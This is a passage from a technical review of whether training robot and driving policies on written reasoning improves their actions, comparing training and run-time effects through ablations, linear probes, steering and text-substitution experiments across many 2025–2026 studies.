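The extra demonstrations account for 9 of the 20 points between the top row and the best result. The other 11 points, a little over two standard errors, are the training effect. This effect also carried over to tasks outside the alignment data. Success at shaking a bottle rose from 45% to 54%, and at moving a can next to a pot from 20% to 26%. Neither rise is convincing alone, but over all three tasks the rate rose from 48% to 57%, about 2.5 standard errors. Alignment to a single encoding per episode did not transfer, with 143 successes in 300 over the three tasks, one fewer than without any reasoning.

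The variant closest to embodied CoT, which predicts the text as tokens, scored five points below training with no reasoning. That difference is within the noise, but the result does not reproduce the gain that Chen and colleagues found. The main network in this policy is not a pretrained language model, so learning to predict text may help it less than it would help one that is.

The 58% row shows that an arbitrary target can do harm. The researchers take it as evidence that the content of the text matters, but it can't show that the explanations of cause and effect help, because the best variant is also trained on which phase each movement belongs to. Four unrelated sentences, one per phase, would be a fairer control. The researchers also froze the main network after alignment and got 0%, which they read as proof that the benefit is in its weights. But a network trained on human hand movements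 might well fail on a robot arm without further training, whatever it had learned from the text.

### Which labels help, and which do harm

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, from June 2026, is the largest study of reasoning data and introduced the policy ERVLA. The researchers annotated 978,743 robot trajectories containing 226 million time steps, roughly ninety times as many as Zawalski and colleagues. Before building ERVLA, they used a simpler model, based on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, to test which parts of the reasoning text help. This model writes the chosen parts and then outputs action tokens. They tested it on VLABench, a simulated benchmark that includes unfamiliar object categories, indirect instructions and new textures.

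The first row below gives success rates without reasoning text. The other rows give the change in percentage points for policies trained with the named field. In the last two columns, the model trained on BridgeData V2 before VLABench.

| Field | VLABench only | Bridge first | Bridge first, with reasoning dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
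| Movement phrase | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Future path of the gripper in the image | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Current gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object bounding boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| All eight fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

The movement phrase and the gripper path (which the paper calls a point trajectory) help most, and both are coarse summaries of what the robot did next. Stating the goal or the plan alone doesn't help, and the small losses are probably noise. High-level text seems to help only when combined with other text. Adding the written explanation of the subtask to the movement phrase raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points.

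The harm from boxes and gripper positions appears only after pretraining on Bridge. VLABench's coordinates are nearly exact, like LIBERO's, but the object detector's boxes for Bridge vary widely between almost identical frames. The network has to learn different answers for the same scene, which the researchers call CoT contamination. Pretraining on Bridge raised the policy without reasoning by 6.2 points, but the policy with gripper positions by only 1.3 and the one with boxes by 1.5, so the noisy labels cancelled most of the benefit of the extra data.

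Reasoning dropout, which left out the text in half of the examples, brought both policies back to within about a point of the policy without reasoning. But these policies learned to write the text before the action, so the table doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect at run time. Noisy labels may have damaged the network's features, or the policy may have written a wrong box at run time and then reached for it. Dropout would reduce either kind of harm, because the network sees fewer bad labels and relies less on its own text. The paper does not state whether the dropout policies wrote text when tested.

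A further experiment used the same action tokens with nine vision-language models and suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on the underlying model. On familiar VLABench tasks, training with all the reasoning fields cut the success rate of PaliGemma-2, a three-billion-parameter model, from 26.8% to 15.4%, but raised that of the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 24.8% to 40.8%. Some of this could be chance, since without reasoning the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored far below the four-billion-parameter version (38.2%), which is hard to explain by ability. Hybrid Training also used PaliGemma-2 but gained from reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning text had two short parts with accurate labels.

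### More data, and a 16-point training effect

The same team pre-trained the model that writes text before action tokens on increasing amounts of annotated data, with reasoning dropout throughout. Pre-training on Bridge alone raised eight of nine benchmark scores, by at most 1.2 points. When the researchers added three more collections, all nine scores fell to between 1.6 and 3.6 points below those of a model with no pre-training. They attribute the decline to errors carrying over from the long, noisy text into the action tokens that follow it.

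That may be right, but the experiment has no version trained on the same four collections without reasoning. The added recordings come from different robots and could have hurt performance by themselves. ERVLA improved steadily with more data, which shows that the data was useful to at least one policy. But ERVLA also produces its actions in a different way, and this difference in architecture may explain why it scaled better. Another design with a separate action head, whose training errors were not used to update the language model, also gained little from more data, so writing before acting is not the only obstacle to scaling.

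ERVLA has a separate action head. A switch in the prompt indicates whether reasoning text will follow, and half of the training examples include that text. In an auxiliary training task called the choice branch, the language model also proposes five candidate movements and estimates the error of each. The benchmark tests did not require reasoning text.

On LIBERO-Plus, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a version with the same action training but no reasoning supervision. On VLABench, the rates were 53.2% and 40.9%. These gains of about 16 and 12 points came from training, since ERVLA wrote no text at run time, and they are the best evidence that the effect holds at this scale. Removing reasoning supervision hurt most when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose, cutting success from 75.3% to 43.2%. Labels that describe where the gripper is and where it should go next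 could plausibly help most in that situation.

However, the 16 points depend on the choice branch. A version with reasoning supervision but no choice branch reached 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus, worse than the version with the branch but no reasoning. The researchers did not report a version with neither, so it is unknown how much reasoning supervision would add to a policy without the branch.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* also compares ERVLA with the original embodied CoT policy, which scored 24.3% on LIBERO-Plus and succeeded in 24% of physical robot trials, compared with 55% for ERVLA. Those gaps are weak evidence about the effect of writing out reasoning, because the two policies also differ in their underlying model, pre-training data and action output, and the older one has to pause while it writes. According to the appendix, ERVLA can run with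 full text, with text that it refreshes occasionally, or with none. Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the same weights with and without text, so the claim that writing would hold ERVLA back remains untested.

### Hiding the text from the action head

Lu and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid such mixed comparisons. They trained three versions of a policy in which a language model feeds a separate action head. In the first, the action head can attend to the reasoning text that the language model has just written. The second, TacitVLA, masks that text from the head but is otherwise identical, with the same data, prompts, training sequence and optimiser. The third trains without reasoning. Comparing TacitVLA with the third version isolates the effect of learning to write reasoning, and comparing it with the first isolates the effect of letting the head attend to the text.

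They ran the comparison on LIBERO, on a driving benchmark and on two sets of manipulation tasks that require memory. TacitVLA matched the version that reads its text on all four, and responded up to 3.4 times faster. On LIBERO and the driving benchmark, writing took up 53% to 70% of the time for each decision. The two versions have different weights, so the comparison does not give a run-time effect in the strict sense. But the version with access to the text had every opportunity to learn to use it and gained nothing measurable. (The decide-then-explain policies of Lin and colleagues also compute actions without reading the text, but they differ from think-then-act policies in training too.)

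This result seems to conflict with that of Chen and colleagues' co-training recipe, which also hid the text from the actions but kept only about a fifth of the gain. As an auxiliary task, TacitVLA's language model learns to predict a second, tokenised copy of the action after the text, and those tokens can attend to the text. This may explain the difference, because it trains the language model to predict actions from reasoning even though the head that moves the robot has no access to the text. Hybrid Training, π0.5 and ERVLA all include such training. Hiding the text from the auxiliary tokens too would test the explanation.

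A policy cannot stop writing altogether on the memory tasks. If a robot has to press a button a set number of times, neither the camera image nor the policy's weights contain the number of presses so far, so the policy needs notes at run time. The reasoning policies keep a written list of the subtasks they have attempted and consult it for each later decision. TacitVLA still writes these entries, but does so while the arm is moving, so writing doesn't delay the current action. Lu and colleagues report gains of up to 17.1 points over the version without reasoning, but on the memory tasks that version also lacks the list. Gains on those tasks therefore combine the effect of training on reasoning with the benefit of having notes.

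## What training on reasoning changes inside the network

If a policy trained on reasoning performs better even when it generates no reasoning at run time, the improvement must be in its weights. Success rates don't show what changed. The policy might locate objects more accurately, or it might perceive the scene as before but translate it into movement better. Distinguishing between these requires measurements inside the network.

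### Reading features with a linear probe

As a transformer processes an image and an instruction, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in OpenVLA. These vectors are the layer's representation of the input, or its features. A linear probe tests whether they contain a particular fact. The researcher freezes the network, records the vector h at one layer for many camera frames, and fits a simple formula that predicts the fact from h. For an object's position p, the formula is

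p̂ = W h + b

The simulator supplies the true positions. The researcher fits W and b on some frames and tests them on others, using the score

R² = 1 − Σ‖p̂ − p‖² / Σ‖p − p̄‖²

where p̄ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. *ProbeAct* (2026), which uses such a probe to help policies recover from failures, compared probes across layers. Position was easiest to read in the shallow and middle layers and harder to read in the deeper ones.

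The probe is deliberately linear, so it succeeds only if a weighted sum of the features already gives the position. A more flexible probe could compute the position from raw visual detail, so its success would reveal little about the network.

However, a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, probed seven VLAs and could read an object's mass from their features with better than chance accuracy. Xu then made objects heavier in LIBERO and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. Most of the six policies tested this way lifted the heavier objects much as before, and success rates fell. Showing that a policy uses a feature requires an intervention, such as changing the feature and checking whether the arm moves differently.

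### How predicting text could change the features behind an action

The same weights predict the text and the action, so each training step combines corrections from both. Suppose the annotation gives the left edge of a cup as pixel 124 and the network predicts 160. The correction passes back through the attention links to the features at the image positions, adjusting the weights so that the cup's edge is easier to read from those features next time. Those weights also process the image when the policy predicts an action, so the action can draw on a better estimate of where the cup is.

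The text also provides far more of the training signal than the action does. Each step has about 350 tokens, and seven of them encode the movement, so text accounts for about 98% of the prediction errors if every token has equal weight.

Training can also shape the features computed at the text positions if the action tokens can attend to them. These features depend on the word at each position and, through attention, on the image. Gradients from the action loss flow back through the text positions, so the network learns to compute features there that help it choose actions. A policy that writes no text at run time can't use these features. This training can still help it, but only through weights that the direct path from image to action also uses. Reasoning dropout trains both paths in one network.

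Where a silent policy keeps its improvement may depend on its design. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked selected attention links in policies that received an instruction but no reasoning text. When π0.5's action tokens could not attend to the image, success on LIBERO's long tasks fell from 93.5% to zero. When they could not attend to the instruction text, success fell to 39% on the long tasks but stayed above 96% on the other three suites. OpenVLA failed completely on all four suites without access to the prompt text. A search for better features in π0.5 should therefore start at the image positions, while in OpenVLA the prompt positions also matter.

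### Why pre-training might beat co-training

In simulation, reasoning pre-training beat co-training by 3.5 percentage points, although both teach the network to write the same text and neither lets action prediction attend to it. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the two tasks share parameters. In co-training, the network learns to predict actions while its reasoning features are still poor, so it learns to map images to actions without them and doesn't switch when they improve. The two tasks then rely on largely separate parameters. In pre-training, the whole network first learns to write the text, so action training starts from weights already used for reasoning and tends to reuse them.

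Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features and hurt performance on unfamiliar inputs, and that training only a new output layer can avoid the damage. This suggests that co-training should instead outperform pre-training, because it keeps practising the text and so preserves the reasoning features, while action training after pre-training could distort them. Chen and colleagues reply that preserving features helps little if the actions don't depend on them. They add that distortion seems to do little harm, since on the real arm the pre-trained policy matched or beat full embodied CoT on all but one of the tasks with unfamiliar objects.

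That evidence is thin. The pre-trained policy won two tasks by five successes to four, in six trials each, tied a third, and failed every trial of the reaching task. A policy with damaged object features could produce that pattern. Chen and colleagues also never tested co-training on the arm. They do suggest a useful test of their explanation, which is to use a larger and more varied reasoning dataset. This should force the two tasks to share parameters, which would make co-training work better.

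Teaching a vision-language model an embodied skill first does not always improve the robot policy built from it. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on tasks such as pointing at objects and judging distances, then turned them into policies by adding a small action module. Fine-tuning on one dataset raised the model's score on that dataset's own test by 60%, and another dataset improved pointing by about 20%. None of the resulting policies beat the one built from the original model on Calvin, a simulated benchmark of chained tasks, and most were slightly worse.

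Pre-training on action tokens did help in the same study, provided the vision encoder (the part that turns pixels into features) was also updated. It raised success on simulated Bridge tasks from 27.6% to 45.7% when the encoder was then frozen during policy training, but by only 3.1 points, or three trials in 96, when the encoder kept learning. Skills closely tied to movement seem to transfer better than general spatial knowledge. That could explain why pre-training helped Chen and colleagues, whose text includes the next movement and describes the same frames that the policy later learns to act on.

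### What action training does to existing features

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 simulated demonstrations and trained a linear probe to sort ordinary photographs into 100 categories. The probe's accuracy fell from 79.9% before fine-tuning to 77.5% after. It was 82.1% when they added a loss that kept the policy's middle-layer image features close to those of a separate, frozen vision model.

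The loss of knowledge looks much larger in their other test. The vision-language model that OpenVLA is built on picked out a named public-information sign 62% of the time, while OpenVLA put a carrot on the right sign 24% of the time. For colours, both scored 69%. But the vision-language model answered a written question and OpenVLA had to move an arm, so some of the gap on signs may come from the difference in task.

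Freezing the vision encoder to protect its features doesn't work either. When Kachaev and colleagues tried it, success dropped to 5% or less in every test condition. Zhang and colleagues also found large losses, on real images as well as simulated ones. This supports Chen and colleagues' reply to the distortion argument, that features have to adapt to control.

Action training can also improve features. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) replaced the policy's action output with a lookup that finds the stored frame with the most similar features and reuses its action. Fine-tuning on LIBERO improved the lookup's performance on LIBERO-Plus by 5 to 37 points in seven of eight models. In the π0 model, though, the lookup's success on ordinary LIBERO fell from 86.9% to 17.9%. In Xu's probes, the features of the object's name encoded 11 of 12 object properties less clearly in the seven VLAs than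 in the vision-language models they came from, but the VLAs' camera features changed little and encoded mass slightly better.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports an ablation of ERVLA without the choice branch. In this version, preventing the action head's errors from updating the language model raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 61.9% to 76.5%. The full model does better still, even though these errors do update its language model. The errors are therefore not harmful in themselves, but they may be when the language model has no action task of its own to organise its features.

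### Other explanations for the same success rates

A training effect could come from better features, or from extra information in the annotated demonstrations, such as object boxes and plans, that a policy trained on actions alone never sees. In the ERVLA team's VLABench tests, even nearly exact boxes did not help, while movement phrases and gripper paths did. This seems to count against the extra information explanation, because boxes should help most if new facts about the scene produced the gain. Movement phrases and gripper paths come from the robot's own recorded motion, which the action labels already largely contain. However, the tests did not isolate the training effect.

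Scaffolding supplies the labels only as input and gives only a small gain, which also suggests that having them in the training data is not enough. But predicting the labels is also how their information would get into the features, so this account is hard to separate from representation learning. A better control would train a small extra output to predict the same boxes and movements as numbers. If that policy gained as much, the language and step-by-step format would be unnecessary for the gain.

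**Regularisation** is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning a large network on a few thousand demonstrations can make it memorise them and forget what it learned earlier, and an additional training task can reduce both problems. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes training on text alongside actions as one remedy for the loss of vision-language ability. Such protection can help even without reasoning. When Kachaev and colleagues added a training loss for this purpose, success rose from 53% to 61% with changed objects and instructions, and from 66% to 72% with changed visuals.

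Co-training is the closest test of this account, because the text task continues throughout action training. But it improved LIBERO results much less than pre-training did, where the text task stops before action training begins. Protection during action training therefore can't be the main source of the gain on LIBERO. Extra training targets don't always help, either. Aligning features with the bare instruction lowered success in the bottle-adjusting experiments. None of these studies included the obvious control of training on the same amount of text about unrelated pictures.

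Training on reasoning could also raise success by giving the network an **easier learning order** (the curriculum hypothesis), without improving its features. The network might represent the scene as a standard VLA does but learn a more general way of turning that representation into movement. Scaffolding isolates this effect, which amounts to about a third of the full gain. Dropout also provides the easier order, so some of its advantage may come from that.

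### Do stronger vision-language models make stronger policies?

If reasoning text connects a vision-language model's knowledge to a policy's actions, a better model should benefit more from it. The ERVLA team tested this with nine starting models. The table extends the earlier results on familiar tasks to the average over VLABench's five tracks. It lists the models in order of their average score on general vision-language tests.

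| Starting model | General score | Actions only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 46.5 | 19.5% | 14.0% |
| Florence-2-large | 52.0 | 18.7% | 13.7% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 61.8 | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 63.2 | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.5 | 19.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.5 | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.9 | 18.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74.9 | 24.4% | 28.2% |
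| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.9 | 18.0% | 30.0% |

Without reasoning, the strength of the starting model barely predicts how well the policy performs. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.3, on a scale from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). With reasoning, it is 0.85. Reasoning lowers the scores of the two weakest models by about five points and raises the strongest model's score by twelve. The researchers conclude that embodied CoT turns general knowledge into features that are useful for action.

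The LIBERO scores provide much weaker support for this, because the correlation is already 0.87 without reasoning and rises to 0.98 with it. Stronger models made stronger policies either way. The VLABench scores without reasoning also fall within a narrow range, 18% to 24%, so chance differences between training runs could easily change the models' ranking. And if the policies wrote text when tested, the stronger models may have gained from writing more accurate text, and the weakest may have lost from writing bad text. Neither effect would require a change in the features a policy uses when it acts without writing.

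Other teams disagree about whether a policy needs reasoning to benefit from a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues, whose policies did not use reasoning, found that model strength correlated strongly with policy performance on Calvin but not on LIBERO's long tasks or the simulated Bridge tasks, where Kosmos-2, the smallest model, did best. But *VLANeXt Family* (2026) reports that stronger models generally produced stronger policies, and suggests that its larger action module could make better use of them. *VLA Foundry* (2026) also improved its policy by switching to a stronger and larger model. Reasoning text and a more capable action module may both be ways to use a model's knowledge.

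### The missing comparison

None of these studies probes two policies that differ only in whether they trained on reasoning. Chen and colleagues leave the effect on learning dynamics to future work, and the ERVLA team infers a change in features from success rates. The closest measurement is in *GaussVLA* (2026), where a linear probe for an object's position scored an R² of 0.34 on plain image features, 0.66 after a module that adds geometry, and 0.78 at the model's reasoning tokens. All three scores come from one trained model, so they show that position becomes easier to decode as the model processes the image, but not what the model would have learned without reasoning.

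The training recipes of Chen and colleagues would suit the missing experiment well. A team could train a policy with each recipe several times on LIBERO, run every policy without reasoning text on the same new frames, and probe each layer for object locations. It would need to probe both the image token positions and the position that produces the first action token, since information can be present at the image tokens without reaching the action.

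The team would then have to change the feature and see what the arm does. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls this steering, which means adding a multiple of some direction to the features and checking that the physical outcome shifts accordingly. The team would shift the encoded position of the cup a few centimetres to the left and measure whether the gripper also moves left.

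| Explanation | What the probes should find | What steering should find |
|---|---|---|
| Better features, reused for action | Clearer object positions after pre-training, dropout and co-training | The arm follows strongly after pre-training and dropout, weakly after co-training |
| Regularisation | Better general visual features, with no special gain for object positions | No particular difference between recipes |
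| Easier learning order | Much the same features as a standard VLA | The arm follows more strongly after scaffolding and dropout |

Co-training gives the clearest test. If Chen and colleagues are right about separate parameters, a probe should find the cup's position about as easily in the co-trained network as in the pre-trained one, but changing that encoded position should hardly affect how the arm moves.

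## The case that the text guides the robot as it acts, and the reply

The text a policy writes before acting contains no new facts about the scene, because the network computes it from the same images and instruction that it uses for the action. Supporters of the run-time explanation argue that the text can still help by clarifying what an unclear instruction refers to, breaking a hard prediction into easier ones, and giving a person something to correct. Experiments support all of these claims to some degree, but most show only that the action depends on the text, not that the text raises the success rate.

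### Why writing a step down could make it easier to carry out

Suppose a person tells a robot to put the edible object in the bowl, and the table holds a carrot and a sponge. Without text, the network must identify the edible object, locate it and choose a motion, all in the computation for one action. Few demonstrations come with such an instruction, but once the policy has written "move to the carrot", the rest of the problem resembles the many demonstrations in which an arm moves to a carrot. In the earlier notation, p(a | r, o, l) only has to fit the reading of the instruction in r, rather than cover every reading as p(a | o, l) must.

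Written text can also keep a policy committed to one choice. A policy that chooses again at every step might start toward one object and then switch to another. In their main tests, Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level text fixed for five steps at a time. In their 25-trial comparison on three tasks, success was 72% with the fixed text and 63% when all the text was rewritten at every step. These are too few trials to show that keeping the text fixed helps, but it did no visible harm.

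*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on a VLA that controls three kinds of robot, argues that writing out intermediate steps makes the task easier. Turning an instruction such as "sort the clothes by colour" directly into arm movements is difficult. The model instead writes a short step, such as moving the gripper left toward the clothes, and then turns that step into movement. Writing the step draws on what the underlying vision-language model already knows about pictures and words. Turning the step into movement is a simpler mapping, which robot recordings can teach more easily.

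Splitting the task into writing a step and then carrying it out helps only if the two stages together fail less often than a policy that goes directly to the action. To use invented numbers, a policy that writes the right step 90% of the time and carries out a right step 90% of the time succeeds in 81% of cases. That is better than a direct policy that succeeds in 75% of cases, but worse than one that succeeds in 85%. So the same method could help a weak policy and hold back a strong one.

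### Where the original policy gained most

Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 real-robot trials of each policy, half with the camera in its usual position and half with it moved. With the usual view, embodied CoT succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for an OpenVLA policy trained on the same Bridge recordings. With the camera moved, the figures were 64% and 30%. The team also tested a policy that wrote only about the plan and subtasks, with no movement phrase, gripper position or bounding boxes. The table shows the number of successes for each policy, calculated from the published percentages and added up across the two camera views.

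| Type of task | Trials | No reasoning | Plan and subtasks only | Full embodied CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 | 67 | 60 | 72 |
| Spatial relations | 88 | 19 | 41 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 80 | 19 | 34 | 46 |
| Unfamiliar instructions | 56 | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| **All** | **314** | **117** | **151** | **203** |

Success rose most on unfamiliar instructions, from 21% to 71%. These instructions use phrases like "the edible object" or "any object that is not yellow", and they are where reasoning should help most if the argument about unclear instructions is right. On familiar tasks, where the instruction already names everything, the gain was five more successes in 90 attempts.

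The middle column complicates this. A policy that writes subtasks can replace "the edible object" with "the carrot", yet it had only four more successes on unfamiliar instructions than the policy without reasoning. The other 24 extra successes came only with the full text, which also gives movements and locations. Perhaps naming the object helps only if the policy also ties the name to a place in the image. Or the policy with the shorter text may have named the wrong objects, which we can't tell from the success counts. For spatial relations, by contrast, plans and subtasks alone brought 22 of the 26 extra successes.

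All of these gains combine the effects of training and run time. Chen and colleagues' later Bridge results suggest that more than half of the gain on that arm came from generating the text at run time.

### Correcting a robot in words

In the original study, Zawalski and colleagues asked the robot to pick up a screwdriver, but the policy labelled a hammer as the screwdriver in its text, and the arm reached for the hammer. A person reading the text could see the mistake and, if the arm follows the text, fix it by correcting the label.

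They tested this on three of their hardest tasks: putting a mushroom in a tall cup, picking up an unfamiliar object, and picking up an object that is not yellow. The policy succeeded 32% of the time on its own and 80% of the time when a human operator could interrupt once per attempt to correct it. The operator might say "the cup is tall" or hint at where the screwdriver lay. ChatGPT then rewrote the policy's reasoning text to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten text for the next five steps.

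The researchers gave the same help to OpenVLA and to RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. Neither writes reasoning, so ChatGPT rewrote the instruction to include the remark. Both gained less than the embodied CoT policy. Advice from a person is therefore not enough unless the policy can use it. But these two models had trained on short commands, and an instruction that also explains where to find the screwdriver was unlike anything in their robot data. The embodied CoT policy received its correction in a format it had trained on throughout.

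A rise of 48 points is larger than any run-time effect measured so far, but it came from correct text supplied by an operator, who could see which object was the screwdriver when the policy had got that wrong. The run-time effect is the gain from text that the policy writes unaided. In the Hybrid Training experiments of Mazzaglia and colleagues, solver-written directions had an effect similar to that of the operator's corrections, while the network's own text added little. The correction experiment also had no condition in which the operator interrupted but left the text unchanged, so the pause itself may account for a little of the gain.

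Zawalski and colleagues warn that a policy could write one plan and then deviate from it, but they found that the text often correlated strongly with the robot's actions. That correlation would also appear if the network computed a movement first and then generated text to match it. The correction experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the text from outside and the outcome changed too.

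### Thinking on and off in a large robot model

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also tests one model with and without "thinking", the company's name for writing reasoning text before an action, which users can turn on or off at run time. The benchmark consists of tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. The researchers alternated between the two conditions on the same physical robots so that changes in lighting or wear would affect both equally. They scored progress through each task, giving partial credit for completed steps.

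The report describes a sizable improvement from turning thinking on but shows the scores only in a chart. The result agrees with the household test in *π0.5*, where the same model also did best when it wrote its subtasks. Both tests used long tasks, which require a robot to keep track of what comes next.

The published example shows how the text might help with this. A humanoid robot packs objects into a bag, and its text gives the next step and describes each arm's motion. When the hand has grasped a tennis ball, the step changes from picking it up to putting it in the bag. Later a water bottle slips from the right hand and lands near the left. The step changes to picking it up with the left hand, and the arm then recovers the bottle. The researchers take these changes as a sign that the model recognises when a step has succeeded or failed.

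The test has two weaknesses as evidence for the run-time explanation. The report doesn't say how often the model was trained on multi-step instructions without text, so turning thinking off may have put it in an unfamiliar situation. The researchers also believe that dividing the task into steps caused the gain, but a test that only removes the text can't show this. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer version of the model in November 2026, but the older report's comparison remains one of the few on physical robots that switch the text on and off in one model.

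Another experiment in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* keeps the same VLA but changes the model that writes its instructions. On eight long tasks, a separate reasoning model planned the steps and passed them to the VLA in words. When the planner was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, 44.5% of subtasks failed, compared with 22% when it was a model trained to reason about physical scenes. Most of the difference came from planning errors, which fell from 25.5% to 9%. The VLA on its own, with thinking on, reached at most 44% progress on these tasks, while the VLA with the better planner often came close to 80%. Some tasks required a web search, which the VLA could not do, so the quality of the text doesn't explain all of that last gap. But the comparison of planners shows that a robot acting on written steps does better when the steps are better.

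### Emptying the plan

Substitution tests show more directly that text can control an action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* describes an experiment in which a policy called GraspVLA received reasoning text for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the task in the reasoning text in 94.20% of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a small policy with 0.9 billion parameters, trained on labels written by a much larger vision-language model. The policy writes a plan at the start of each episode. Before each chunk of eight movements, it writes which phase of the plan it has reached, whether the gripper is open and what comes next. A separate action head takes the network's internal state after this text as input.

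The researchers used 20 episodes from LIBERO's spatial suite and 20 from its goal suite, all of which the policy completed without intervention. They then repeated the episodes with altered text.

| Change at run time | Spatial suite | Goal suite | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Plan emptied | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 60% |
| Plan for a different task | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 55% |
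| All reasoning text removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The plan matters more in the goal suite, where all ten tasks take place in one scene and only words distinguish them. In the spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the words only specify which of two identical bowls to take. A plan therefore affects the outcome most when the image does not determine the goal.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the plan's content shapes the action. The drop of 40 to 45 points is far too large to be chance. But the policy did almost as well with a false plan as with an empty one, succeeding 22 times instead of 24. With a plan for the wrong task, it still completed the instructed task in more than half the episodes. If it simply carried out its plan, it should have failed nearly every time, so it must get much of its information from the instruction and the image.

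An empty plan may do harm mainly because the policy was never trained to act without a plan. Emptying the plan also disrupted the text that followed. On the spatial suite, the phase given in the policy's text jumped backward in 13% of chunks, up from 0.8%. The result of removing all the text is even harder to interpret because the removal also changes the position from which the action head reads, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

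In the same paper, the researchers retrained the policy without any reasoning text and tested it on 2,402 altered versions of the spatial tasks from LIBERO-Plus. Success fell from 87.6% to 84.2%. When they removed only the plan from training, it fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The 3.4-point drop combines the training and run-time effects of reasoning. So unless training on the text made the policy worse, writing it at run time can't have added more than about three points on that benchmark. Yet emptying the plan lowered success by 20 points on ordinary spatial tasks when the policy had been trained with one. The two experiments used different versions of the tasks, and the retrained policies had only half as much training, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most of the 20-point drop probably came from removing an input the policy had been trained to use.

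### Following a wrong text

Lin and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto base the reply to the run-time explanation on this distinction. They first tested driving models on recorded scenes. In the navigation task, the model chooses a direction in an underground car park, for example to reach the exit or the lift. In the path task, it predicts five points on the car's route toward a target on an open road. The team compared both outputs with correct answers instead of letting the model drive, so a mistake had no effect on the next scene.

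Their main model, with seven billion parameters, wrote a description of the scene and an analysis before making its decision. It scored 72.14% on navigation F1, which combines precision and recall. The researchers then replaced the text in every example with one fixed passage about a right-turn exit sign, ending in the decision to turn right. The score fell to 11.84%. In a second test, they kept the model's own description of each scene and reversed only the direction in its conclusion, for example from left to right, and the score was 16.80%.

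These tests show that the text can determine the decision. The second test doesn't rule out simple copying, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does and that it shows the model follows the reasoning. The altered text still described a left-turn sign, then stated a decision to turn right. A model that copied the last direction in the text would also turn right and fail in the same way, whereas one that used the whole argument might have detected the contradiction.

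The path task fits this reading. The model's text describes roughly where to steer but doesn't list the points of the route, so the model has no finished answer to copy. The fixed wrong text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A movement phrase such as "move left" in embodied CoT falls between the two cases, because it gives the direction of a motion but not the exact command.

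### Two measures of contribution

To compare the influence of the image with that of the text, Lin and colleagues define two quantities. The visual conditional contribution, c_v, measures how much the image raises the log-probability of the correct decision. The reasoning conditional contribution, c_r, does the same for the text:

c_v = log p(a | o, l) − log p(a | õ, l)

c_r = log p(a | o, l, r) − log p(a | o, l, r̃)

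Here a is the correct decision, õ is a black image that replaces the real one, and r̃ is a run of padding tokens as long as the reasoning text r. The researchers average both quantities over the test examples. A value of zero means that removing the content made no difference on average, and a negative value means that the content hindered the correct decision.

For think-then-act, the text had a large effect only when it contained the decision. In the navigation task, where it did, c_r was 1.81. With natural logarithms, this means the text made the correct decision about six times as probable as padding did. The figure for c_v was 0.25, a factor of about 1.3. In the path task, where the text didn't contain the decision, c_r was only 0.09 and c_v was 0.48.

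Neither quantity measures benefit. A policy trained only with text will do badly when padding replaces the text, even if it would have lost little by being trained to act directly. The image can also matter more than c_v indicates. If the black image replaces the real one only after the model has written its text, facts from the real image can still reach the decision through that text.

### Weaker models gained, stronger ones lost

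Lin and colleagues trained models with and without reasoning from three starting points, which had the same architecture but different amounts of earlier training. The weakest had learned only a basic connection between images and words, the second had also trained on general driving data, and the third had trained further on traffic signs and road markings.

| Starting model | Navigation F1 without text | With text before the decision | Change |
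|---|---|---|---|
| Basic image and word training | 63.73% | 68.89% | +5.16 |
| General driving training added | 70.40% | 69.13% | −1.27 |
| Signs and markings added | 73.49% | 72.14% | −1.35 |

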